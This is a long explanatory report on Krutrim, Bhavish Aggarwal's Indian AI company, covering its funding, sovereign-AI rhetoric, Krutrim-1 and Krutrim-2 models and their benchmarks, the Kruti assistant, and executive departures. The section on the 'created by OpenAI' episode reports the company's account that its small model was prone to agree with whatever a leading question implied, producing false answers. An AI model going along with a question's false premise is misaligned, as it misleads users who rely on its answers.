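# The leadership of Krutrim, Bhavish Aggarwal's Indian AI company

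## What is Krutrim, and what did Bhavish Aggarwal say it would do?

Krutrim is an Indian artificial intelligence company that Bhavish Aggarwal founded in 2023. Its name is the Sanskrit word for "artificial". Aggarwal wanted the company to build everything an AI service in India would need: language models that work in Indian languages, the data centres and cloud service that run them, and eventually the chips inside those data centres. In January 2024 investors valued Krutrim at $1 billion, which made it India's first AI "unicorn", a private company worth at least that much. Sil's *Can Bhavish Aggarwal Drag Ola Krutrim Out Of The Rut?* reported that by May 2026 Krutrim had paused its work on models and chips, shut down its consumer assistant and turned to renting out computing power.

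### Aggarwal and the Ola companies

Aggarwal was born in 1985 to two doctors and grew up in Ludhiana, in Punjab. He earned a computer science degree at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay and then spent two years at Microsoft. According to the World Economic Forum, he filed two patents and published three papers there. His first venture, a travel site, failed. He then started Ola Cabs, a ride-hailing service now named Ola Consumer, with his classmate Ankit Bhati around the end of 2010.

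Uber arrived in India in 2013 with far more capital than Ola. Aggarwal refused to merge with it, according to a 2024 profile in Outlook Business, although the Japanese investor SoftBank had invested in both companies and did not want them to split the market. In 2017 he founded Ola Electric to make electric vehicles and batteries. He announced a scooter factory in the state of Tamil Nadu in 2020 and had it running within a year. The first scooters reached customers in December 2021, and several caught fire the following spring. Ola Electric's market share still rose from 6% to 35% in three years, but its losses also rose, to ₹1,578 crore (₹15.78 billion) in the year to March 2024.

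Before moving into AI, Aggarwal had built ride-hailing and scooter businesses quickly, raising a great deal of money and competing with bigger companies. He had not yet shown that either business could cover its costs. Inc42, an Indian start-up news site, reported in August 2024 that the parent company of Ola Cabs lost ₹772 crore in the financial year that ended just before he founded Krutrim.

### Founding, ownership and the first money

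Aggarwal registered Krutrim SI Designs Private Limited on 5 April 2023 with paid-up capital of ₹1 lakh (100,000 rupees). BQ Prime's *Ola Founder Bhavish Aggarwal Establishes New Firm For Potential AI Ventures* cited government company records naming two directors, Aggarwal and Krishnamurthy Venugopala Tenneti. Tenneti, a longstanding associate in his late seventies, had advised the board of ANI Technologies, the company behind Ola Cabs, since 2017. His experience was in management advice, so the founding board had no AI researcher.

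The prospectus that Ola Electric filed in July 2024, before it sold shares to the public, shows how Krutrim fitted into the Ola group. Krutrim belonged to Aggarwal's "promoter group", the term in Indian securities rules for the relatives and companies connected to a controlling founder, and was not a subsidiary of Ola Electric. Aggarwal personally held 36.94% of Ola Electric. Arun Sarin, a former chief executive of Vodafone, had by then joined Krutrim's board, and he, Aggarwal and Tenneti all sat on the boards of Krutrim, ANI Technologies and Ola Electric. Krutrim's American subsidiary also had an agreement to provide consultancy to Ola Electric.

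Krutrim's first outside money came from Matrix Partners, an early investor in both Ola Cabs and Ola Electric. In October 2023, *Bhavish Aggarwal’s AI startup raises $24 Mn debt from Matrix* (Manchanada, 2023) reported that Krutrim's board had approved debentures, a form of loan, worth ₹197 crore (about $24 million). Outsiders still had little idea what Krutrim was for. Inc42's *Bhavish Aggarwal’s Krutrim SI Designs Bags $24 Mn Debt Funding* cited unnamed sources who expected the new company to support Ola Electric's operations.

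Three months later, Matrix led the funding round that made Krutrim a unicorn. The company announced on 26 January 2024 that it had raised $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, a month after it first showed a language model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ola Founder’s Krutrim Becomes First $1 Billion Indian AI Startup* (2024). At that valuation, $50 million buys about a twentieth of the company, and the $1 billion figure is extrapolated from the price of that share. Matrix, which has since renamed itself Z47, was already Krutrim's lender and had backed Aggarwal for years. The valuation is therefore good evidence of Matrix's faith in him, but much weaker evidence of what an investor without those ties would have paid for the technology.

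### Why Indian languages are expensive for English models

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. With enough text and computing power, this training produces a system that can answer questions, translate and write.

Models trained mainly on English need more computing time to process Hindi, Tamil or Bengali. The software that splits text into tokens learns its pieces from the training text, so it tends to keep common English words whole and break Indian words into many fragments, each of which takes time to process. There is also much less text in these languages to learn from, so developers have to gather or write more. AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, explains that good examples must cover local idioms, slang and the mixing of languages in daily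 speech.

### Aggarwal's case for an Indian AI

Aggarwal proposed what is usually called sovereign AI, in which one country builds and controls the models, data and computing. He argued for it in speeches, posts and interviews from December 2023 onwards, and each part of his argument leads to the next.

When Bhavish Aggarwal unveiled Krutrim's first model in December 2023, he complained that "all AI models called LLMs are trained largely in English", as quoted in BW Disrupt's *Ola Founder Bhavish Aggarwal Unveils Startup Krutrim*. The Bangkok Post reported that he called his own model "uniquely Indian" at the launch and said it could follow Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English. He later extended the complaint to culture. In an interview with the news agency ANI on 7 July 2024, published in India Tribune's *One day, we'll say ‘tumse nah ho payega’*, he said that if you ask ChatGPT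 about India "it'll answer something from the New York Times", because most Indian material is not online. He said foreign AI would "culturally subsume us" unless Indians built their own. He added that Krutrim had hired people with doctorates in Sanskrit to direct its training toward primary sources such as the Vedas and the Mahabharata.

In the same interview, parts of which ran in ThePrint's *Ola founder coins term ‘techno-colonialism’*, Aggarwal said that India produces a fifth of the world's data but stores only a tenth of that at home. He said foreign companies process the rest into AI, which is "brought back into India, and sold to us in dollars". He called this "techno-colonialism" and compared it with the East India Company, which shipped out Indian cotton and sold back cloth. He also put the world's computing industry at $20 trillion and India's IT services companies at $300 billion,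 and rounded India's share to 2% (it is 1.5%).

He concluded from this that India needed the full stack, so Krutrim would build models, a cloud and a chip. "Data centers and the cloud cannot be outside of India," he told ANI, and the chip was "very highly important also". He called the plan a 10-to-20-year vision in which "everything will not happen at once", but his near-term dates were much bolder. At the launch he had promised server prototypes by mid-2024 and production by the end of 2025, and in July 2024 he hoped for a ChatGPT-class model in "about a year or so".

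The first step of the argument is sound as far as language goes, for the reasons of cost and scarcity given above. The data figures are weaker. Aggarwal supported his 20% figure by pointing to India's share of the world's population, which is only a guess at how much data Indians produce.

The larger difficulty is justifying the move from models to chips. Poor service in Hindi is a reason to train a model on Hindi, but a company can do that on rented foreign hardware, so the case for an Indian chip has to rest on dependence alone. Krutrim would design its chip but leave the manufacturing to foundries in places such as Taiwan, Korea or the United States, as Aggarwal explained in Outlook Business' *Unique Irony, India Design Imprint in Every Chip But No India Chip*. An Indian design made in Taiwan would reduce India's reliance on American chip designers but would not end its reliance on foreign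 factories.

### Sam Altman's "hopeless"

Aggarwal's favourite example of foreign condescension was a remark that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made on a visit to India in June 2023. At an event in Delhi, Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist who had once run Google in India, asked Altman whether an Indian start-up could build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie products like ChatGPT. According to Analytics Drift, which printed the question at length, Anandan asked where three very smart engineers with $10 million each, "not 100", could build something substantial.

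Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", that they shouldn't try, and that it was "your job to like try anyway". He said he believed both things. *'Taken out of context'* (Dixit, 2023) describes what followed. C. P. Gurnani, who then ran the IT company Tech Mahindra, posted the clip and wrote "CHALLENGE ACCEPTED". Altman answered that the question had been about competing with $10 million, "which I really do think is not going to work", as quoted by SightsIn Plus. He added that this was the wrong question and that the right one, as The Free Press Journal summarised him, was what Indian start-ups could do that nobody had done before. Gurnani accepted the clarification.

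Thirteen months later, Aggarwal told ANI that Altman had come to India and said "tumse na ho payega", Hindi for "you won't be able to do it". He said Indians would one day go to the Bay Area and say it back. He called the remark "genuinely wrong" and attributed it to a "white man burden" among Californians who think they have to save humanity. He did not mention the $10 million or the invitation to try.

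Later accounts also tend to treat the remark as the origin of Krutrim. Sil writes that Aggarwal set about incorporating the company in the weeks and months after Altman spoke. But company records show that he had registered it two months before the remark.

Altman has softened his position slightly. When he returned to Delhi in February 2025, he said that staying at the frontier of pre-trained models was still expensive, but that small models and distillation, in which developers train a cheaper model on the output of a stronger one, had made useful work "doable", according to Storyboard18. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, who shared the stage, asked why India could not do for language models what it had done with its low-cost Moon missions.

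Apart from his joke about saving humanity, Aggarwal said almost nothing in that interview about the larger fears around AI. The risks he named were economic and cultural. He expected AI to disrupt jobs, especially white-collar work over the next five years, and thought the answer was to adopt it faster. He showed little interest in regulation. The contests over data "are not legal battles", he said, but battles of technology. He wanted people who create data to own it and receive credit for it, and he thought India would have to invest, with government incentives, for "a decade or two".

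### The pronoun dispute and the exit from Azure

On 6 May 2024 Aggarwal posted a screenshot on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. He had asked the site's chatbot "Who is Bhavish Aggarwal?" and its reply referred to him as "they". He wrote that he hoped this "pronoun illness" would not reach India. LinkedIn removed the post under its Professional Community Policies. On X, Aggarwal called the removal an imposition of politics on Indian users. In a post that NDTV quoted, he wrote that it was "exactly why we need to build our own tech and AI in India". He said LinkedIn then removed a second post without telling him.

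In a post on 11 May, Aggarwal announced that Ola, a big customer of Microsoft's cloud service Azure, would move its "entire workload" to Krutrim's cloud within a week in reprisal. He offered a free year on Krutrim's cloud to any developer who also left Azure, "as long as you don't go back". *Indian Values Vs Western 'Wokeness'* (Mukesh, 2024) reproduced much of the post, in which Aggarwal also defended his record on diversity by pointing to Ola's women-only scooter plant and its nearly 5,000 workers.

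Ola completed the move by 22 May, eleven days after the announcement, according to DCD, a trade publication on data centres. Ola planned to leave Amazon's cloud next. Aggarwal said that more than 2,500 developers had taken up the free offer. In a post he seems to have since deleted, he put the daily revenue loss from leaving Azure at between ₹5 lakh and ₹25 lakh, roughly $6,000 to $30,000.

The episode supports part of his argument. A foreign company did decide what an Indian businessman could publish about its own product, and his only recourse was another foreign platform. But moving Ola's computing from Azure to Krutrim did not change this, because LinkedIn's moderators still control what appears on LinkedIn. Aggarwal presented Ola's departures from Azure and Google Maps as a contest between global giants and homegrown technology, but Inc42 judged that cutting costs best explained them.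 Aggarwal himself claimed that dropping Google Maps would save ₹100 crore a year. Ola could have had both motives, and the move to Krutrim also gave its young cloud business a large customer it did not have to compete for.

### Admirers and doubters

Many people thought the aim was good. In September 2023, Wadhwa and Gupta (2023) argued in *Fortune* that Altman's remark showed Silicon Valley's ignorance, and cited India's Moon landing the month before as a rebuttal. Other Indian founders had the same aim, and Inc42's *Can Bhavish Aggarwal’s Krutrim Take On ChatGPT* listed Zoho, Tech Mahindra and the start-up Sarvam AI among those building their own models. Some of the engineers Krutrim hired left long careers at Intel. Outlook Business' *Ola's Krutrim in Crisis*, an otherwise harsh account from early 2026, describes senior recruits who joined for the national mission as well as the pay. This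 suggests that the patriotism was not only marketing.

One of the doubters' two complaints was about the story Aggarwal told. In a 2024 profile, Outlook Business said he was good at stretching anecdotes to fit his narrative, and noted that his talk of techno-colonialism left out the global investment firms that had supplied much of his early funding. That is somewhat inconsistent, but Aggarwal could take foreign capital and still be right that India relies too heavily on foreign computing.

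The other complaint, that Krutrim claimed more than its products could deliver, is more damaging. When the company opened its chatbot to the public in early 2024, users posted screenshots in which it described itself as "created by OpenAI". Krutrim blamed an open-source dataset it had used in fine-tuning, according to Inshorts' *'I'm created by OpenAI,' says AI bot unveiled by Ola's Bhavish*. That explanation is plausible, since ChatGPT text was common in public datasets at the time, but the mistake was awkward for a new model promoted for its Indian sources. In 2026, Sil recalled that Inc42 and many others had challenged some of Krutrim's claims when Aggarwal first made them. Sil also thought that Sarvam and another Indian company, Gnani.ai, had since proved such models could be built in India. If so, Aggarwal was right about what was possible, and the explanation he attributed to Altman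 doesn't account for Krutrim's troubles.

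## What models and products did Krutrim release, and how good were they?

Krutrim released two language models, a group of smaller models for speech, images and translation, a mapping service and an assistant app called Kruti. It also announced a third language model, a hundred times the size of the first, but did not release it. The two released language models have different implications for Aggarwal's case for sovereign AI, because Krutrim trained the first from scratch but built the second on a design from the French company Mistral. The first was weak, and the second was much better.

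### The launch and the chatbot

Aggarwal unveiled the first model on 15 December 2023. Analytics India Magazine quoted him as insisting that it was "not just a wrapper on some existing API", meaning that it did not simply pass users' questions to another company's model. He also denied that Krutrim had merely fine-tuned an existing model, that is, trained it a little further on new data. In a launch statement printed by Entrepreneur, the company said that it had trained the model on over 2 trillion tokens and that the model did better on five well-known English tests. The company also promised a more capable version, Krutrim Pro, that would handle more than text. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Krutrim Rolls out India's First Multilingual Large Language Model* reported that a test version of the chatbot was due in January and Krutrim Pro in the following quarter.

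Krutrim published no technical paper to support these claims. *Ola CEO unveils AI model Krutrim, but details sketchy* (Das, 2023) reported that the company had not made clear where its training data came from. The chatbot opened to the public in February 2024, about a month late. Aggarwal called it "our first-generation product" and asked for feedback, according to Free Press Journal's *Ola Founder Bhavish Aggarwal Launches 'Krutrim AI' To Rival OpenAI's ChatGPT*. Krutrim Pro seems never to have been released. The company's timeline of releases, in Krutrim AI Labs' *India's Frontier AI Research Lab*, runs to February 2025 and does not list it.

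### How Krutrim built its first model

*Krutrim LLM* (Kallappa, Kamble and colleagues, 2025) later gave the missing details of the model now known as Krutrim-1. It has 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The team trained it on 2 trillion tokens from web pages, books, Wikipedia and other sources, including hundreds of billions of tokens in Indian languages. They had to seek out the Indian-language text because it makes up only about 1% of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that most developers start from. The model had trouble learning Hindi from short passages and Gujarati from long ones, so the team concluded that each language needs both.

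The team also trained its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, so that Indian words would break into fewer pieces. The tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from very small units and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often in the training text. Krutrim used both English and Indian-language text, so that common Hindi or Tamil words would also become single tokens.

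A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 billion arithmetic operations for each token, so halving the number of tokens in a Hindi sentence roughly halves the computation needed to process it. It also lets twice as much Hindi fit into the 4,096 tokens Krutrim-1 can process at once. Kallappa and colleagues do not report how large the reduction was in practice.

Their figures also allow a check on the claim that Krutrim trained the model itself. A standard rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter per token, two to make each prediction and four to work out the corrections:

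6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8 × 10²² operations

Kallappa and colleagues give 10²³, which is the same order of magnitude. Krutrim used Nvidia's H100 chips, and at the speeds developers usually get from them, 80 would take about a month to do this much computation. Krutrim AI Labs dates the start of training to September 2023, so the company had time to finish before the December launch. This doesn't prove that Krutrim did the training, but the claim is plausible, and the effort was modest by the standards of the time.

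### How well Krutrim-1 did on tests

Kallappa and colleagues compared Krutrim-1's English performance with that of Llama-2 7B chat, an open Meta model of the same size. Krutrim-1 scored higher on 10 of the 16 tasks in their table, with a reported average of 0.569 against 0.552. It did better on general knowledge (0.51 against 0.472 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam) and worse on simple arithmetic (0.06 against 0.16). It also lost narrowly on HellaSwag, one of the five tests that Krutrim had boasted about at the launch. The 16 rows in the table actually average 0.561 and 0.545. The text at one point mentions 17 tasks, so a row may be missing, but Krutrim-1's average lead is under 0.02 either way.

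The team left Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, two stronger open models, out of its comparisons because their developers had used far more computing power and data. That is reasonable for judging how efficiently Krutrim trained its model, but it makes the comparisons less useful to someone choosing a model, who could download Mistral 7B for free. The team also said these models do poorly in Indian languages, but that was a good reason to include them in the Indian-language tests.

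The main comparison in those tests was with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original free version of ChatGPT. Krutrim-1 matched or beat it in every comparison in the tables, often by a wide margin. For example, Krutrim-1 scored between 0.94 and 0.97 across eight languages at judging whether a text is positive or negative, while GPT-3.5 scored between 0.50 and 0.96.

There are good reasons to distrust these results. GPT-3.5's scores for translation and for recognising paraphrases are identical in all seven languages, from 0.72 in Bengali to 0.34 in Telugu. The tasks and their scoring methods differ, so at least one row is almost certainly a copying error. Kallappa and colleagues also write that Krutrim-1 beat GPT-3.5 at recognising paraphrases in every language except Bengali, but in their table it wins in Bengali by 0.91 to 0.72.

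The scoring is a bigger problem. For several tasks the team used BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer, so near misses can score well. In one of those tasks, IndicCOPA, the model has to choose the more plausible of two causes or effects, and Krutrim-1 scored between 0.83 and 0.89. When Krutrim retested the model for the release of its successor and counted correct choices instead, it scored 0.51, about the same as guessing. Its score for telling positive texts from negative ones fell to 0.65, although both tests measured that by accuracy. The retest was harder because the model was given no worked examples, compared with three in the original. Even so, a model that depends so heavily on examples is much less useful than the original scores suggest.

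Kallappa and colleagues are more candid about factual errors. Before their fixes, the model invented facts in about a third of its answers to factual questions. They connected it to web search and trained it to answer only from the sources it retrieved, to point out false premises and to decline when it found no answer. Accuracy rose from 68.67% in the launch version to 79.13%, and wrong answers fell from 18.93% to 7.47%. The model declined about one in eight questions both times, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more often. Two unnamed search assistants scored 77.43% and 80.87% for accuracy. Krutrim's own staff graded the answers, and the paper doesn't give the number of questions.

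The paper covers safety only briefly. The team trained the model on about 20,000 safety examples using direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They noted that the model began to lose some of its language skills if the mix of languages wasn't balanced. They report no test of how often the model still gave harmful answers. Krutrim's documentation for its second model warns that the model may produce toxic or biased text and advises human oversight in sensitive uses. Neither document sets out a safety policy, such as tests a model must pass before release.

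### "Created by OpenAI"

In some of the early 2024 screenshots in which the chatbot named OpenAI as its maker, it identified itself as GPT-3.5, according to Benzinga's *Bhavish Aggarwal's Krutrim AI Accused of Being ChatGPT Rip Off*, and people suspected that Aggarwal had put a new label on ChatGPT. It made plainer mistakes as well. Asked a leading question about China winning the World Cup, it replied that China had won the 1983 cricket tournament by beating Australia. (India won it.)

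Pratik Desai, who founded the farming chatbot company KissanAI, publicly suggested ways to train the model to stop naming OpenAI as its creator. Krutrim thanked him and replied with its explanation about the fine-tuning dataset, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Why Ola's Krutrim is Showing OpenAI as its Creator*. A year later, in its launch post for Krutrim-2, the company conceded that the first model "left a lot to be desired". It now blamed the error on the amount of AI-written text on the web and the model's small size, which it said made the model prone to agree with whatever a question implied. TelecomLive's *Ola's Krutrim faces fresh scrutiny* covered a recurrence of the error in February 2025.

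The company's explanation, that ChatGPT's answers had contaminated its training data, is more convincing than the suspicion that it was secretly reselling GPT-3.5. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers will pick up its way of introducing itself, so the screenshots are consistent with either account. Krutrim also later released Krutrim-1 for anyone to download and inspect. In the company's own retest, the model solved 7% of a set of school mathematics problems and none of a set of programming problems. GPT-3.5 was far better at both, so a chatbot secretly running on it would have been better than Krutrim's.

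### Krutrim-2 and the open releases

On 4 February 2025 the company launched a research arm, Krutrim AI Lab, with a statement carried in AIwire's *Krutrim Secures $230M for AI Research in India, Launches New Frontier Lab* (2025). It published Krutrim-1 and Krutrim-2 around the same time, along with several specialised models. Chitrarth answers questions about images and Dhwani handles speech, and both use Krutrim-1 as their language component. Vyakyarth converts Indian-language text into numbers that a search engine can compare. It also released a translation model and BharatBench, a new set of tests.

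Krutrim-2 has 12 billion parameters and can process 128,000 tokens at once, about 30 times as many as Krutrim-1. According to its model card, the documentation published with it, Krutrim built it on the architecture of Mistral NeMo 12B, an open model by Mistral and Nvidia. The scores below are also from the card, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test | Krutrim-1 | Mistral NeMo 12B | Krutrim-2 | GPT-4o |
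|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 47 | 68 | 63 | 86 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7 | 74 | 71 | 89 |
| Programming, best of ten tries (HumanEval) | 0 | 23 | 80 | 90 |
| Following instructions (IF_Eval) | 27 | 46 | 73 | 84 |
| Positive or negative text, Indian languages | 65 | 70 | 95 | 98 |
| Cause and effect, Indian languages | 51 | 58 | 80 | 91 |
| Logical inference, Indian languages | 47 | 54 | 55 | 75 |
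| Translation from English (Flores) | 41 | 34 | 48 | 48 |

Krutrim-2 was a large improvement on Krutrim-1. Compared with Mistral's own version, it was much better in Indian languages and at following instructions but lost some general knowledge. It matched GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, in translation from English, which is an achievement for a 12-billion-parameter model because GPT-4o was presumably much larger.

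The company claimed more than this, however. It described Krutrim-2's English results as equivalent to those of models five to ten times its size. But Llama-3.3-70B, which is about six times as large, scored 82 on general knowledge and 93 on mathematics. (Krutrim took those two figures from published results, so the test conditions may differ.)

BharatBench deserves similar caution. Krutrim created it because existing Indian-language tests were mostly translations of English ones and missed much of Indian culture. Krutrim reported that Krutrim-2 finished in the top three on five of the seven tasks, but only six models took part, including Krutrim-1 and Mistral NeMo. All five tasks use BERTScore, a lenient measure that gave even Krutrim-1 a score of 86 on the cultural questions, against 89 for GPT-4o. The other two tasks are scored by the number of correct answers, and Krutrim-2 came fourth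 on both, behind the three larger models.

Some of the better evidence for Krutrim-2 comes from how the company's researchers used it. For *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) needed models to write training text in ten Indian languages and had people compare the candidates. They chose Krutrim-2 to write directly in seven of the ten, sometimes alongside Google's Gemma or Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers were judging their own company's model, but they did not always favor Krutrim, and chose a model from its competitor Sarvam to translate a large English dataset.

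Few outsiders adopted Krutrim-2. Its page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, showed 364 downloads in a month in spring 2025. In January 2026, Outlook Business put downloads of the company's open models at about a thousand a month, compared with millions for popular ones. Krutrim's entry for Krutrim-2 on the Indian government's model portal had 33 downloads by November 2026. *Krutrim's Layoffs Cloud the Future of Its Next AI Model Launch* (Bhushan, 2025) cites an Economic Times report that attributed the slow uptake of the company's models and cloud products mainly to poor documentation and immature technology.

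### How Indian is Krutrim-2?

Agarwal and Jain (2026), who work at the government agency that runs India's national identity system, sort models into three tiers in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*. The first tier is for models that an Indian organisation trained from scratch on computers in India or under Indian control, with a significant share of Indian data. The second is for Indian-led models with global components, such as foreign cloud computing, foreign training software or a mixture of Indian and global data. The third is for foreign models that an Indian organisation has adapted.

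They place Krutrim-2 in the second tier. The definition fits what Krutrim has disclosed, since an Indian company led the work but used a foreign design and a mixture of English and Indian data. But the classification depends on what "built on the architecture" means. The second tier is right if Krutrim used only Mistral's plan for how the model's parts connect and trained every parameter itself. If it started from parameters Mistral had already trained, Krutrim-2 looks more like an adapted foreign model.

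The evidence suggests that Krutrim built Krutrim-2 from the trained Mistral NeMo model, rather than using only its design. NVIDIA wrote in *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers* that Krutrim was developing its model "using Mistral NeMo 12B", which sounds like the trained model. Krutrim says it trained Krutrim-2 between December 2024 and January 2025, a short time for training from scratch. Manoj and colleagues include the first Krutrim model, but not the second, in their list of the few Indian models trained from scratch. This evidence is not conclusive, because Krutrim also describes its work as "pre-training", the usual word for the first and largest stage of training.

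Building on an open model was legitimate and probably the better engineering decision, but it was close to what Aggarwal had dismissed at the launch. It also didn't keep Krutrim near the front for long. When Agarwal and Jain did their survey in August 2026, the best Indian score on MMLU was Sarvam's 90.6, and the leading American and Chinese developers they looked at had stopped reporting MMLU scores because the test had become too easy.

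### Kruti, from plan to withdrawal

Krutrim launched its assistant, Kruti, in June 2025. Users could speak or type to it to book cabs, order food, pay bills, create images and do research, and it remembered earlier conversations. It ran on Krutrim-2 and was also available inside Ola's ride-hailing app. Other companies could add it to their products with a developer kit. According to Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's AI Bet Hits Another Snag as Kruti Goes Offline*, Krutrim promoted it as the first Indian assistant to go beyond passive chatbot answers.

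The assistant arrived about a year late. Unnamed sources told Outlook Business that in July 2024 Aggarwal set the goal of turning the chatbot into a full assistant, and that the team worked long hours for 30 days to build it. By the time it was ready, they said, he seemed to have lost interest. In early 2025 he wanted something like Perplexity, an American search service that answers questions in prose, and staff who had been training models had to switch to building it. Former employees also said that Krutrim Maps, the company's rival to Google Maps, launched without a dedicated sales team, so product managers had to sell it themselves. The Ola group declined to comment to the magazine.

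Kruti attracted few users. Bhushan cites the research firm Sensor Tower's estimate of 270,000 downloads between June and early September 2025. Outlook Business found "over 100,000" downloads listed on Google Play on 13 December. The figures are compatible because Google Play shows only broad bands, and the next starts at 500,000. Both are far below the more than 110 million users ChatGPT had in India that September.

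The Kruti app disappeared from app stores in April 2026, ten months after its launch, according to Inshorts' *Bhavish Aggarwal's Krutrim shifts from AI model development to cloud services*. Its website also stopped working. People who tried to reach the assistant through Ola's site saw a notice that it was under maintenance and would return soon.

### The fate of Krutrim-3

At a Lenovo event in India in 2025, Ola's chief information officer, Navendu Agarwal, announced a model with 700 billion parameters. CIO Insider quoted him calling it "an answer from India". Krutrim planned to develop it on a new supercomputer built with Lenovo, which was to be India's largest, according to DCD's *Lenovo partners with Krutrim to build India's largest supercomputer*. By the same rule of thumb, training a conventional model of that size on the 2 trillion tokens used for Krutrim-1 would take a hundred times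 as much computing as Krutrim-1 did. A model that large would normally need far more text.

Krutrim was still working on Krutrim-3 in September 2025, Bhushan reported, though layoffs and departures had put its release in doubt. That November, Manoj and colleagues described the company's collection of 540 billion tokens of AI-written text in Indian languages. Such a model could have used this data, but the one they trained from scratch to test it had only 1 billion parameters. By May 2026 the company had paused its language-model work, according to Sil. Krutrim's own account of its change of direction that month, in Rediff's *How Krutrim Became India's First AI Unicorn* (2026), mentions a pause in chip design but not Krutrim-3. In August, Agarwal and Jain still used Krutrim-2 to represent the company.

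## Who has run Krutrim under Aggarwal, who left, and why?

Aggarwal has run Krutrim himself since he founded it, and most of the people who led parts of it under him have left. By May 2026 the press had named 20 managers and executives who had left, including the heads of business, engineering and AI. Most of those whose tenure was reported stayed between a year and 18 months. Nearly all the accounts of why people left come from former staff who spoke to reporters anonymously, so they are worth checking against the dates.

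### Who left, and when

Ravi Jain ran Krutrim's business side. According to Board Stewardship's *Ola Krutrim AI’s Business Head Ravi Jain Has Stepped Down*, he joined Ola in 2021, held posts at Ola Cars and Ola Electric, and moved to Krutrim in mid-2023. Business Standard's *Bhavish Aggarwal-founded Krutrim AI's business head Ravi Jain resigns* (2024) reports that he quit in October 2024 after about three years, but he had spent only about half of that time at Krutrim. The company declined to comment.

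Inc42's *Ola Krutrim Business Head Ravi Jain Resigns* called Ravi Jain's resignation Krutrim's first top-level exit, but it was probably only the first that reporters heard about. In March 2025, SightsIn Plus' *Ola AI Division Krutrim Struggles with HR Issues Amid Expansion* named six other leaders who had left, including the vice-president for products and the head of AI engineering, and said most of the exits came between March and November 2024. Krutrim launched its chatbot and its cloud that same year.

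Two more managers left early in 2025, according to Inc42's *Ola Steps Up Hiring For Krutrim AI Labs Amid Exits*. One was Ashish Kumar, the applied AI director, who had been there about a year. Mountain Echo's *Krutrim AI Expands Teams Amid Leadership Exodus* dates his exit to early 2024, but Inc42's date of February 2025 is more likely, because the earlier date would mean he joined before Aggarwal registered the company.

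*Krutrim Faces Third Round of Layoffs and Leadership Departures* (Sharma, 2025) lists six senior people who left between April and early September 2025. Outlook Business also reports the departures of Dinesh Mittal, the head of engineering, and Sharath Adavanne, a director of applied AI. Mittal and Rajesh Jayaram, a hardware architect, each left after about a year at Krutrim. Mittal had spent ten years at Intel, and Jayaram more than twenty.

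Sil reported that by May 2026 Krutrim had also lost its founding head of AI, Chandra Khatri, and its senior vice-president for product, Sunit S. RAISE Summit's *Chandra Khatri*, a speaker profile for a 2025 conference, described Khatri's job as building everything "from chips to AI cloud" to language models, which covered nearly all of Aggarwal's plan. Sunit S had returned to Krutrim for a second stint in spring 2025, when a spokesperson expressed confidence in his leadership.

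The chip team also shrank. Sambit Sahu and Ragu Barathalwar, both former Intel engineers, founded the chip start-up Bodhi Computing in March 2023, according to RISC-V International's *India RISC-V gets lift from Tenstorrent JV with Bodhi Computing* (2023). Krutrim then bought it, and Sahu later left. In November 2025, *Krutrim’s semicon team exits loom over chip plans* (Mathew, 2025) reported that close to half a dozen senior members of the chip team had left since September. Sahi's *13 Key Leaders Resign from Ola Electric* (2026) counted ten by May 2026, plus three leaders from the AI team. Sahi's article is a weak source because it treats both teams as parts of Ola Electric, but Sil's sources also said that most of Bodhi's staff had left.

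| Person | Role at Krutrim | Departure, and tenure where known | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi Jain | Business head | October–November 2024, after about 18 months | SightsIn Plus |
| Vipul Shah | Vice-president, products | By March 2025, probably in 2024 | SightsIn Plus |
| Gautam Bhargava | Vice-president, head of AI engineering | By March 2025, probably in 2024 | SightsIn Plus |
| Ashok Jagannathan | Vice-president | By March 2025, probably in 2024 | SightsIn Plus |
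| Samrat Saha | Director, machine learning | By March 2025, probably in 2024 | SightsIn Plus |
| Achal Kumar Mall | Director, product management | By March 2025, probably in 2024 | SightsIn Plus |
| Mikhil Raj | Senior director, product management | By March 2025, probably in 2024 | SightsIn Plus |
| Priyanka Nayak | Senior engineering manager | January 2025, after 18 months | Inc42 |
| Ashish Kumar | Director, applied AI | February 2025, after about a year | Inc42 |
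| Goutham Ramkumar | Director, evaluation and AI data | April–September 2025 | Sharma |
| Rajesh Jayaram | Senior director, hardware architect | April–September 2025, after about a year | Sharma; Outlook Business |
| Ramesh Babu Giri | Head of software engineering, AI servers | April–September 2025 | Sharma |
| Vineet Agarwal | Director, corporate finance and investor relations | April–September 2025 | Sharma |
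| Ajay Raut | Senior director, cloud architect | April–September 2025 | Sharma |
| Kishore Kulkarni | Senior technologist | April–September 2025 | Sharma |
| Dinesh Mittal | Head of engineering | By January 2026, after about a year | Outlook Business |
| Sharath Adavanne | Director, applied AI | By January 2026 | Outlook Business |
| Chandra Khatri | Founding head of AI | By May 2026 | Sil |
| Sunit S | Senior vice-president, product | By May 2026, about a year after returning | Sil |
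| Sambit Sahu | Chip design; co-founder of Bodhi Computing | By May 2026 | Sil |
| Bhavish Aggarwal | Founder and chief executive | In charge, May 2026 | Sil |
| Navendu Agarwal | Senior vice-president, head of business | In post, May 2026 | Sil |
| Raguraman Barathalwar | Chief technology officer, vice-president of engineering | In post, May 2026 | Sil |
| Sheetal Chittawar | Director, silicon strategy | In post, May 2026 | Sil |

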